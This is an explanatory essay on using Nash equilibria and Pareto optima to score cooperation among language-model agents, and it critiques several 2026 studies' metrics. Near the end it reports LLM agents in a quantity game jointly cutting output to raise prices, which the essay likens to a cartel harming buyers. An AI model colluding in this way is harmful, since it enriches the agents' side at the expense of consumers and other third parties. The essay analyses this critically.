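# Nash equilibria and Pareto optima as benchmarks for cooperation in AI agents

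## Nash equilibrium, Pareto optimum and the gap between them

AI agents are programs that take a series of actions to carry out a task. Most are now built on large language models. Developers run them in teams to analyse data or write software, and the agents in a team often share a limited resource. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) gives the examples of hours on shared processors and credits for paid online services. How can one tell whether agents that share a task or a resource are cooperating?

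The quality of a team's finished work is a poor guide to how well its members cooperated. A report may be good because one strong member did everything, or bad even though every member did its share. Some researchers have therefore borrowed a method from experimental economics. They have agents play small games in which every combination of choices earns a known number of points, and compare the agents' choices with two outcomes, the Nash equilibrium and the Pareto optimum, which they can work out beforehand with a table and some arithmetic. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could earn more by changing only its own choice. In a Pareto optimum, no player could earn more unless another earned less.

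### One game and its four outcomes

In game theory, a game has players, a list of actions for each player, and rules that assign each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of actions. The payoff need not capture everything the player cares about. A strategy is a player's full plan for the game. If the players act only once and at the same time, a strategy is just an action, or a set of probabilities for choosing among the actions.

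Suppose two agents hold one credit each. Either can spend its credit on cleaning a data file that the other needs, which saves the other agent two credits. They choose once, at the same time, and cannot make binding promises. In game theory, an agent "cooperates" if it cleans the file and "defects" if it keeps its credit. If both cooperate, each gives up one credit, gains two and ends with 2. If both defect, each still has 1. If only one cooperates, it ends with 0 and the other with 3.

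| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff, the second number the second agent's.

The example of the data files is invented, but its game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best known in the field. The name comes from a story about two suspects held in separate cells. Each gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) uses the same four payoffs, as does *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had six current language models play the game.

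A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the first agent's best response in both cases, so cooperating is a dominated action, meaning that another action earns the player more whatever the others do. The same holds for the second agent because the table is symmetric. Neither has to predict the other's choice or assume the other is rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

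A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. To find the equilibria of a small game, one can check each cell of the payoff table for a player that would gain by changing its strategy alone. From mutual cooperation, either agent can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one agent cooperates, that agent can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. From mutual defection, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe the same check as an "announcement test", in which all the players announce their strategies at once and the strategies are an equilibrium if nobody wants to reconsider.

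Allowing the agents to randomise does not add a second equilibrium. Let the first agent cooperate with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The first agent's expected payoff is then

1 − *p* + 2*q*.

It controls only *p*, and *p* comes with a minus sign, so it does best by setting *p* to zero. Now add the two agents' payoffs together. The total is

2 + *p* + *q*,

which grows with *p*. Every bit of cooperation by the first agent lowers its own payoff and raises the total. That is the gap between the two reference points.

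An outcome is a Pareto optimum if every change that would benefit one player would harm at least one other. Mutual defection is not a Pareto optimum, because moving to mutual cooperation would raise both agents' payoffs from 1 to 2, though neither agent can bring about that change alone. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto optimum. The two lopsided outcomes are too, since any other outcome would give less to the agent that gets 3. A game usually has many Pareto optima, so a study that needs a single reference point has to use one of them. Most studies use the group optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff, which is usually the symmetric one, and call it "the Pareto optimum". In the table, the group optimum is mutual cooperation, with a total of 4, compared with 3 for each lopsided outcome and 2 for mutual defection.

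Mutual cooperation does not always have the highest total payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs: the lone defector gets the most, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and the lone cooperator. Suppose these payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 3 to 5, both players still have the same reason to defect, but the outcomes where only one defects now total 5, against 4 for mutual cooperation. Some definitions of the game, including one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rule this out by requiring the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. With the original payoffs, that average is 1.5 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the condition holds.

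### A game with two equilibria

In other games, the best outcome for everyone is stable once the players reach it, but reaching it is difficult. The standard example goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters. Two hunters can bring down a stag together. Either can catch a hare alone, whatever the other does, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Skyrms assigns a value of 3 to a hare and 4 to a share of the stag.

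| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominated here. If the other player hunts stag, the best response is to hunt stag, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If the other player hunts hare, the best response is to hunt hare, for 3 rather than 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is better for both players and is also the group optimum, with a total payoff of 8.

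A hunter might still choose hare because hunting stag is risky. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *q* expects 4*q* from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if *q* is above three quarters. Someone who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, expects only 2 from stag and chooses hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant" for this reason. However, Skyrms reports a series of laboratory experiments in which stag was the most frequent choice in the first round. Groups that kept playing settled on all stag or all hare, depending on how many had started with each.

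The two tables represent two kinds of game that studies of AI agents use side by side. In a social dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest case. A coordination game, such as the stag hunt, has several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. Skyrms also cites David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, which is a stag hunt because rowing is worth the effort for each man only if the other rows.

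The obstacle to cooperation depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a reliable promise from the other player to cooperate makes cooperating the best response. The same promise doesn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is still the best response to a player who is certain to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that all the models they tested, large and small, with and without explicit reasoning before the answer, always defected in one-shot social dilemmas. That result alone does not show what the same models would do in a stag hunt.

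The stag hunt also makes it hard to measure how close play comes to "the" Nash equilibrium, because the game has two, and one of them is the group optimum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says the concept "loses much of its appeal" when there is more than one equilibrium, because it no longer gives an obvious answer to what players will or should do.

### Where the concepts come from, and what they leave out

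*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium point in terms of strategies that "counter" one another. One set of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a set of strategies that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that the players may randomise, so a researcher can count on there being an equilibrium to compute. A game may have more than one, and Nash noted that different equilibria may bring the players different payoffs.

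The prisoner's dilemma began as a test of this idea. In January 1950, the month Nash's note appeared, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to show that the equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. They had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. According to Holt and Roth, players in that experiment and many later ones often cooperated at least to some degree. Holt and Roth still find the equilibrium useful where it predicts badly, because it helps identify situations in which individual incentives conflict with other motives. The studies of AI agents use it in much the same way, as a benchmark for measuring behaviour.

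The Pareto optimum is the older concept. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, traces its definition to the Italian economist's 1906 manual of political economy. Pareto wrote that the members of a community enjoy the greatest possible satisfaction when any small move away from their position would please some of them and displease others. The word "optimum" came later, and Ehrgott finds the phrase "Pareto 'optimum'" in a 1950 book by the economist I. M. D. Little.

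Pareto arrived at this wording partly by correcting a mistake. *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) recounts that his first version, from 1894, added up different people's satisfactions. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that satisfactions cannot be summed, and Pareto reworked the argument until it no longer depended on comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. The group optimum again uses a sum, this time of the players' payoffs. This is harmless as arithmetic when the payoffs are credits or tokens, but it goes beyond Pareto and also beyond standard game theory, which does not compare payoffs between players.

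Both definitions classify the outcomes of a game by its payoffs, regardless of the players' motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two saints, neither of whom cares about herself. One wants to feed the starving children of Calcutta, the other those of Bogotá, and an aid agency asks each to name a city. It will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Naming her own city is each saint's best response to anything the other does, so these two unselfish players reach the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma and the children get the smallest donation.

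The example works because in the theory a player's payoffs are supposed to represent everything the player cares about. In an experiment, the experimenter chooses the numbers in the instructions, and the player may care about something else. If the two agents with the data files each value the other's credits exactly as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each of them, a lopsided outcome 3, and mutual defection 2. Cooperating then gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, although the credits in the original table are unchanged. A researcher working from the credits alone would still compute mutual defection as the Nash equilibrium and would record the two agents as far from it.

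Selfish players can also reach the group optimum. In the stag hunt, a hunter who wants only meat will hunt the stag if he is confident enough that his partner will too. The outcome of a game therefore doesn't establish a player's character on its own. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless make this inference in their study of 41 language models, interpreting play near the Pareto optimum as a sign of "effective cooperation" and play near the Nash equilibrium as a sign of "strategic individualism".

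## How play in six games becomes a score and a label

Kumar and colleagues published their study in April 2026 and have since revised it. In the study, a language model plays six games with copies of itself. For each game, the researchers average the model's choices and measure where that average lies between the Nash equilibrium and the group optimum.

The 41 models come from twelve families, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and have from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Kumar and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, partly to spread a fixed budget over more models and partly so that the two commercial models grading reports in their team experiment would not grade their own work. The results therefore describe small and medium-sized models.

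Each simulation has ten players in two groups of five and lasts five rounds, except in one game that needs ten. Every model plays 50 simulations of each game, which makes 2,500 choices per model in a five-round game. Kumar and colleagues checked how fast the averages settle and found that about 20 simulations are enough for a reliable estimate, so chance explains little of the difference between two models' averages.

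An agent first receives a prompt that gives its player number, its group, the rules and how payoffs are calculated. It must answer in a fixed data format, without explanation. In later rounds it also sees a summary of the earlier ones, and in some runs group members can exchange short messages before they choose. Kumar and colleagues also ran versions in which they reworded the instructions, asked the agent to reason step by step, asked it to consider what the other players were thinking, or changed the group sizes and payoffs.

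### The six games

All the games use whole numbers from 0 to 10. The table gives the payoffs for ten players and the two reference points for each game.

| Game | Each player's choice | Payoff to the player | Nash reference | Group-optimum reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Effort *e* | 2 × lowest effort among all ten − *e* | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool | Tokens taken, *x* | *x* + 3 × tokens left in the pool ÷ 10 | 10 | 0 |
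| Common pool with sanctions | Tokens taken, then tokens spent on sanctions | Common-pool payoff − sanctions paid for − 2 × sanctions received | Take 10, sanction nobody | Take 0 |
| Collective risk | Tokens given in each of ten rounds | Tokens kept, with a 50% chance of losing them all if the ten players give fewer than 100 in total | 0 | About 1.25 per round |
| O-ring | Units withdrawn, *w* | 20 − *w* if both teams produce at least 50, otherwise −*w* | "Low" (0) | "High" (6) |
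| Public goods | Ten tokens divided between keeping *k*, a group pool and a global pool | *k* + 2 × group pool ÷ 5 + 1.5 × global pool ÷ 10 | Keep all | All in the group pool |

In the weakest-link, collective risk and O-ring games, the group optimum is also a Nash equilibrium. These games therefore have more than one equilibrium, and the Nash column shows only the one that Kumar and colleagues use as a reference.

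Weakest-link is a stag hunt with ten players. Each player's payoff is twice the lowest effort anyone chooses, minus that player's own effort. If all ten choose 10, each earns 10. If one of them chooses 0 instead, the other nine lose 10 each.

The sanctions game adds a second step to the common pool. After seeing what everyone took, a player can spend a token to take two away from a member of its own group, but not from the other group. Punishing costs tokens and earns none back in that round, so players who care only about their payoffs won't do it in a single round, and the Nash reference for extraction stays at 10. Kumar and colleagues measure only extraction in this game. A group that takes nothing from the pool but spends heavily on sanctions would look perfectly cooperative, even though each token spent on sanctions lowers the group's total payoff by three tokens.

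O-ring takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker's quality is its withdrawal divided by 10. To get a team's output, one multiplies the five qualities together, then by the fraction of a 200-unit pool that all ten workers have left over, and then by 1,000. Kumar and colleagues give the reference points only as "low" and "high", but the formula allows a more exact answer. If everyone withdraws 5, each team produces

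1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 23,

which is too little, and everyone loses 5. If everyone withdraws 6, each team produces

1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54,

so both teams succeed and everyone earns 20 − 6 = 14. Withdrawing 10 also works, but it leaves each worker with only 10. The group optimum is therefore 6. If "high" instead meant 10, a model that always withdrew the maximum would get a perfect score while earning less than it could.

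In the public goods game, a player who keeps a token gets 1 from it. Contributing the token returns 0.4 to that player from the group pool or 0.15 from the global pool, so keeping everything is the best response to anything the others do. If everyone does so, each player earns 10, compared with 20 if everyone gives everything to the group pool and 15 if everyone gives everything to the global pool. The study's main measure counts only contributions to the group pool. A model that gives everything to the global pool therefore scores the same as one that gives nothing, even though its players each earn 5 more and Kumar and colleagues describe that pool as rewarding "universal cooperation".

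### The common pool, step by step

The common-pool game is the easiest one to follow from play to score. Ten players can take tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever they leave triples and is split equally among them.

A player who takes one more token gains 1 but shrinks the regrown pool by 3, which reduces the player's own share by 0.3. The player is therefore 0.7 better off, whatever the others do. Every choice below 10 is dominated, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to take 10. The pool is then empty and each player earns 10.

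For the group, the same token turns 3 into 1. If nobody takes anything, the 100 tokens become 300 and each player earns 30, three times the equilibrium payoff. If everyone takes *x*, each earns

*x* + 3 × (100 − 10*x*) ÷ 10 = 30 − 2*x*.

Kumar and colleagues define their score as a normalised distance that is 0 at the group optimum and 1 at the Nash equilibrium. (They call it "Pareto proximity", which is confusing because a higher number means that play is further from the Pareto optimum.) For a model that takes 4 tokens on average, the distance score is

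(4 − 0) ÷ (10 − 0) = 0.4.

Calculating the score from payoffs also gives 0.4. When players take an average of 4 tokens, they earn an average of 22, which is 8 tokens less than in the best outcome. The full gap between the best outcome and the equilibrium is 20 tokens. In this game, the score is therefore the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the players failed to collect. This interpretation works because the average payoff falls by the same amount with every token taken, and it does not apply to games with thresholds or minimums.

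An average also does not show how the players differ. If all ten take 4, each earns 22. If four players each take 10 and the other six take nothing, the four earn 28 each and the six earn 18 each. The score is 0.4 in both cases. Since all ten players are copies of one model, the second pattern would mean that the model's choices vary a great deal, perhaps by chance, or with the player's number or the history of the game.

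The study's two labels describe the ends of the scale, so it isn't obvious what to call a score of 0.4. Kumar and colleagues count a simulation as near-Pareto only if play is within 20% of the optimum. In the common pool, that would mean taking no more than 2 tokens on average, so a model that takes 4 would not qualify. They give no matching cut-off for individualism.

*ToMPO* (2025), which trains language models to make strategic decisions, also uses a public goods game, but it reports two separate scores. The first measures how close an agent's contribution comes to the amount that would be best for that agent, and a high value counts as evidence of "rational decisions". The second divides the group's total payoff by the highest total possible. (Taking 4 tokens from the common pool would score 22 ÷ 30, or 73%, on this second measure.) An agent that keeps all its tokens in a public goods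 game would thus be a strategic individualist to Kumar and colleagues and a rational decision-maker in *ToMPO*. The labels differ because the two studies have different goals for their models.

### What the models did

In weakest-link, 64% of play was near-Pareto, compared with 2.4% in public goods and 0.5% in the common pool. These must be shares of simulations rather than models, because one model out of 41 would be 2.4%, which is more than the common-pool figure.

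Kumar and colleagues also report average choices for six of the models, three small (Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion) and three larger (Phi-4 with 14 billion, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion).

| Average choice | Three small models | Three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: effort | 9.9 to 10.0 | 6.1 to 9.5 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | 9.5 to 10.0 | 4.1 to 5.3 |
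| Collective risk: tokens given per round | 8.7 to 9.8 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

In the common pool, the larger models earn more because they take less. By the formula above, they earn between 19 and 22 tokens per player, while the small models earn 10 or 11. But even the larger models take far more than 2, so almost no simulation of this game counts as near-Pareto.

The small models look like ideal cooperators in the weakest-link game and pure individualists in the common-pool game. Both descriptions seem wrong to me, or at least unnecessary, as accounts of the models' motives.

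A habit of answering with a high number would produce the whole left-hand column. Kumar and colleagues similarly write that these models "fail to differentiate between game structures" and fall back on extreme choices.

The instructions may have encouraged the habit. The study's printed template for each round's decision requires the total allocation to equal the player's endowment of 10 tokens exactly. This requirement makes sense in public goods, where a player has to divide the tokens. If the agents in weakest-link and the common pool also received it, a model that followed it literally would choose 10 in both games.

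The weakest-link instructions also state the best choice in the sentence "The best outcome for everyone is if all players choose 10", which is followed by a warning that this requires trust. The common-pool instructions warn that over-extraction depletes the pool, but they don't state the best choice. This difference in wording could explain part of the gap between 64% and 0.5%. Kumar and colleagues compared their standard prompts with reworded ones and found no effect on the score, but they pooled all the games, so their estimate cannot rule out an effect in weakest-link alone.

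According to Kumar and colleagues, people who play weakest-link usually drift down to an effort of 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds, so most of the models sustain far more effort than people. In public goods, people give 40% to 60% of their tokens to the group pool in early rounds and less later. A human group that gave half would score 0.5 and would not count as near-Pareto either, so the 2.4% figure is not evidence that the models are less generous than people.

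### Giving too much

In weakest-link, the common pool and public goods, the Nash reference point and the group optimum lie at opposite ends of the range of choices, so no player can go past the optimum. In collective risk, the optimum lies close to the bottom of the range, and the small models go far past it.

Each player in that game receives 100 tokens over ten rounds. If all ten players give 1 token per round, they reach the target of 100 exactly and each keeps 90. If nobody gives anything, each has an even chance of losing all 100 tokens, and so keeps 50 on average. The small models give 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round and keep between 2 and 13, which is less than they would average if none of them gave anything.

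No one gains from their sacrifice either. Ten players who each give about 9 tokens contribute about 90 in the first round and reach the target in the second. The game does not pay out the surplus, so whatever they give in the other eight rounds is lost. The agents see the total contributed so far and the amount still missing, yet they can average 8.7 over ten rounds only if they keep giving long after they meet the target. The label "effective cooperation" fits this behavior poorly, though better than "strategic individualism" does.

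The original version of the game, designed for people, left much less room for such waste. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six people started with €40 each, needed to collect €120 together, and could each give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The fair share was €2 per round, so a player could give at most twice that. In the 41-model study, a player can give ten times its fair share.

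The change in proportions also makes the game easier to get right. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) has language models play a version with a fair share of 2 per round, and says that reaching the target is optimal when the risk of loss is above one half. That fits the original stakes, where a player gives up half its money to protect the other half. In the 41-model study, a player gives up only a tenth, so reaching the target is optimal when the risk exceeds one tenth, and the actual risk is one half. People found the original game hard, and only about half of the groups reached the target even with a 90% risk of losing everything.

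How does the distance score treat a player that gives 9 tokens? Kumar and colleagues define the two ends of the scale but do not give a formula for play that lies beyond them. There are at least three possibilities:

- They could measure the distance from the optimum in either direction without a limit. Giving 9 tokens would then score (9 − 1.25) ÷ 1.25 = 6.2.
- They could measure it in the same way but cap it at 1. Giving 9 tokens would then score the same as giving none.
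- They could count anything past the optimum as 0, and giving 9 tokens would be perfect cooperation.

The score most likely counts overshoot as distance and stops at 1. Collective risk and the common pool with sanctions have the highest average distances of the six games, which would be surprising if excess giving counted as 0. In the regression that relates the score to model size, prompting and type of game, the residual standard deviation is only 0.222, far too small for an uncapped scale on which some models would score around 6.

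If so, near-total generosity and complete free-riding get the same score and, by the study's rule, the same label. This also affects one of the study's main findings, that larger models play closer to the group optimum. In collective risk, the small models named above are further from the optimum because they give too much.

A smaller problem is that the published reference point, a fair share of 1.25, is too high for ten players. The fair share is the target divided by the number of players times the number of rounds, so a target of 100 with ten players and ten rounds gives 1.0. With eight players it would be 1.25. The study's prompts contain other traces of an eight-player design: one version of weakest-link mentions "7 other participants", and the sanctions game divides the pool among "all 8 players". The reference point was probably correct for an earlier design with two groups of four.

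The error hardly matters in tokens, since a player who gives 1.25 per round keeps 87.5 instead of 90. It matters more in the score because the two reference points are so close together. A model that gives 2.1 per round scores 0.68 if the optimum is 1.25, but above 1 before any cap if the optimum is 1.0. The runs with other group sizes have the same problem. With a target of 100, the fair share is about 1.67 for two groups of three and 0.5 for two groups of ten, so a single reference point cannot work for all of them.

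A score based on payoffs avoids some of this. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), a study of agents that have to divide up goals among themselves, adopts one from Sinishaw and colleagues. Let *u* be the team's payoff, *O* the best possible payoff, *W* the worst possible and *N* the payoff at a chosen Nash equilibrium. The score is

(*u* − *N*) ÷ (*O* − *N*) if the team does at least as well as the equilibrium, and

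(*u* − *N*) ÷ (*N* − *W*) if it does worse.

The result is 1 for the best outcome, 0 for the equilibrium and −1 for the worst. The next table shows both scores for collective risk, assuming all ten players give the same total amount. The distance score uses the published optimum of 1.25 and is capped at 1.

| Average given per round | Expected tokens left per player | Distance score (0 is best) | Payoff score (1 is best) |
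|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 45.5 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 87.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 75 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 8.7 | 13 | 1 | −0.74 |
| 9.8 | 2 | 1 | −0.96 |

Players who give 2.5 tokens per round waste some but still end up with 50% more than free-riders can expect, yet the distance score rates the two groups equally. Players who give 0.9 just miss the target, so they give up tokens and get no protection. They do slightly worse than free-riders, but their distance score is much better. This affects how to interpret the larger models' averages of 1.0 to 2.1, which Kumar and colleagues call near-optimal. An average of exactly 1.0 could come from a model that reaches the target every time, or from one that overshoots in half of its simulations and fails in the rest.

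Weakest-link has a similar problem, because the study measures average effort while the payoffs depend on the lowest effort. Suppose nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0. The average effort is 9, which gives a distance score of 0.1 and counts as near-Pareto. But the nine lose 10 tokens each and the tenth earns nothing. This is the lowest possible total in the game, so the payoff score is −1.

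## Which efficient outcome, and efficient for whom

A game can have more than one Pareto optimum. In the prisoner's dilemma with the data files, mutual cooperation is one, but so is one agent exploiting the other, which few people would call cooperation. Kumar and colleagues write that a Pareto optimum "represents the socially efficient outcome", which suggests that each game has only one.

### How many free riders a Pareto optimum allows

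In the common-pool game, each player earns what it takes plus 0.3 for every token left in the pool. Suppose *k* of the ten players take the maximum of 10 and the others take nothing. The pool then holds 100 − 10*k* tokens, so each taker earns

10 + 0.3 × (100 − 10*k*) = 40 − 3*k*,

and each of the others earns 30 − 3*k*.

| Players who take 10 | Each taker earns | Each of the others earns | Total | Distance score | Pareto optimum? |
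|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 300 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 37 | 27 | 280 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 34 | 24 | 260 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 31 | 21 | 240 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 28 | 18 | 220 | 0.4 | No |
| 10 | 10 | – | 100 | 1 | No |

Three takers are still compatible with a Pareto optimum because any change lowers their combined payoff, leaving at least one of them worse off. If one of them leaves a token in the pool, that player loses 1 and each of the three gains 0.3, so together they lose 0.1. If one of the other seven players takes a token, the three together lose 0.9. With four takers, one who leaves a token in the pool loses 1, but the four together gain 1.2 from it. All four would gain by stopping together, since everyone would then earn 30.

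The distance score follows the total payoff, so it ranks outcomes differently. Three takers produce a score of 0.3, which misses the study's cut-off for near-Pareto play. If all ten players take 1 token each, the score is 0.1 and the simulation counts as near-Pareto. Yet everyone earns 28 when they could have had 30, so the outcome isn't a Pareto optimum.

Most people would probably agree with the score here, because three players who empty their share of the pool while seven go without are not cooperating in any ordinary sense. But that judgement depends on totals and equality, which are not part of the definition of a Pareto optimum.

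In the common pool, the outcome with the highest total is also the most equal, so nobody has to choose between the two. In a prisoner's dilemma, they differ if the lone defector's payoff is high enough. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tests models on 38 games, includes a "harsh" version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets nothing. Because exploitation yields a total of 7 and mutual cooperation only 6, a researcher who wanted the highest total would have to score exploitation as the group optimum, and one who kept mutual cooperation as the benchmark would be preferring equality to the total.

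### Unequal players

The choice becomes harder when the players differ. Suppose two agents must divide ten hours of processor time, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. One agent produces 3 points of finished work per hour, and the other produces 1. Every division that uses all ten hours is a Pareto optimum, and there are at least three reasonable ways to pick one.

| Rule | Hours for the faster agent | Points for the faster and slower agent | Total |
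|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10 | 30 and 0 | 30 |
| Equal points | 2.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 15 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 5 | 15 and 5 | 20 |

Nash proposed his bargaining solution in 1950, separately from his equilibrium. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains over what each would have without an agreement. If the faster agent gets *h* hours, the product is 3*h* × (10 − *h*), which is largest at 5. Unlike the other two rules, this one doesn't require comparing one agent's payoff with the other's, because doubling one agent's points doesn't change the result. It favours the agent who would do better without an agreement. If the faster agent could get four hours without one and the slower agent none, the solution would give the faster agent seven.

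Two agents can both be willing to cooperate and still fail because each wants a different efficient outcome. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy to test cooperation between language models, proves that this can happen in its game. Two players border the same neutral province, and only one can have it. Either assignment is a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, but each player prefers the one that gives it the province. If both hold out, the outcome may be worse for both. A researcher who saw only that outcome could easily blame a lack of cooperativeness.

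### Two bidders and a seller

So far the only people who matter have been the players. Many games also affect somebody whose payoff isn't in the table. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each bidder's share of the resource equals its share of all the bids, and each pays what it bid. In the two-bidder example, both value the whole resource at 2, so a bidder that bids *x* against *y* earns

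2*x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

At the Nash equilibrium, both bidders bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but keep 0.9. This is a social dilemma for the bidders, because neither can count on the other to keep bidding 0.1 when the best response to that bid is to bid about 0.35 and keep 1.21.

The agents' behaviour depended on their instructions. When the prompt told them to maximise their payoff "for THIS round only", they gave best responses and settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over several rounds changed their choices slowly, and their behaviour depended on where they started. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, play was unstable and varied with the model.

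The agents bid low when given a more detailed prompt. It explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and costs would fall. It set "a low-bid cooperation state" as the goal and advised the agent to try bidding well below the equilibrium as a signal, match low bids and punish exploitation with high ones. Over three successive trials of ten rounds, the agents approached the best joint payoffs. In one round, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second 0.2. The first earned 0.57, a little more than at the equilibrium, and stayed at 0.1, hoping the other would follow and citing the prompt's "Key Insight" in its written reasoning.

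Yao and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to cooperate if they get the opportunity. The researchers wanted a prompt that was not "too heavy handed", but theirs gives the agents the goal, the opening move and the punishment. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agents can carry out a cooperative plan than that they are inclined to make one.

The seller's income is missing from the payoffs, though it is easy to add.

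| | Both bid 0.5 | Both bid 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders' payoffs, together | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Seller's income | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The bidders' shares and the total of 2 are the same in both cases. The "cooperation" moves 0.8 from the seller to the bidders. Once the seller counts as a player, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so the Nash equilibrium is also a Pareto optimum. Yao and colleagues connect the bidders' low equilibrium payoffs with a theorem that selfish bidding in this kind of auction can waste up to a quarter of the resource's value. But that waste comes from giving too much of the resource to bidders who value it less, which cannot happen when both bidders value it equally.

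In their second game, cooperation reduces the total quantity. Two players choose quantities *x* and *y*, and the first earns 15*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*). In the original set-up, the players pay a price that rises with the total quantity. The same payoffs describe two firms that have no costs and sell at a price of 15 minus the total quantity. This is the textbook Cournot model of competition. At the equilibrium, each firm produces 5, the price is 5 and each earns 25.

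The agents began there. One of them cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both chose 3.75, the quantity that maximises their joint earnings. Each earned 28.1. This lower output raises the price from 5 to 7.5 and reduces the buyers' surplus, the value of the goods to them minus what they pay, from 50 to 28.1. The firms gain 6.25 between them and the buyers lose almost 22. In a real market, two firms that restrict output together to raise the price are a cartel.

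Yao and colleagues also estimate how much weight each agent's choices put on the other's payoff. The weight rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 when both choose 3.75, which they describe as growing trust. But in the last round the agent plays its exact best response, and the weight returns to 0. An agent that cared intrinsically about its partner's payoff would have had no reason to stop then.

The agents' behaviour also depended on how unequal the players' valuations were. When the gap was small, they kept choosing similar quantities, but when it was large, they switched abruptly to best responses. The payoffs make this less surprising. If the valuations are 15 and 12 instead of 15 each, the players earn 36 and 9 at the equilibrium. The highest total, 56.25, requires the weaker player to produce and earn nothing, so near-Nash play by that player is hardly a failure to cooperate.

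### The same scale with the opposite verdict

Economists who study pricing software have measured play on this scale for years, and they worry when the score is high. Their usual measure is a profit index that Emilio Calvano and colleagues introduced in 2020:

(profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

Monopoly profit is what the sellers would earn if they set prices jointly to maximise their total profit, so it is their group optimum. Like the payoff score for collective risk, the profit index is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the group optimum. In the common pool, the same formula equals 1 minus the distance score, so players who earn 22 each have a distance score of 0.4 and a profit index of 0.6. The two agents that settled on 3.75 in the quantity game would have an index of 1, which a competition authority would take as a sign of perfect collusion.

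Whether an outcome is called "efficient" depends on whose gains are counted. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the Nash equilibrium of a market with identical goods "efficient" because prices there are close to the cost of production, which is good for consumers. Yao and colleagues call the equilibrium inefficient because the players could earn more. Both are right, the first about consumers and the second about the players.

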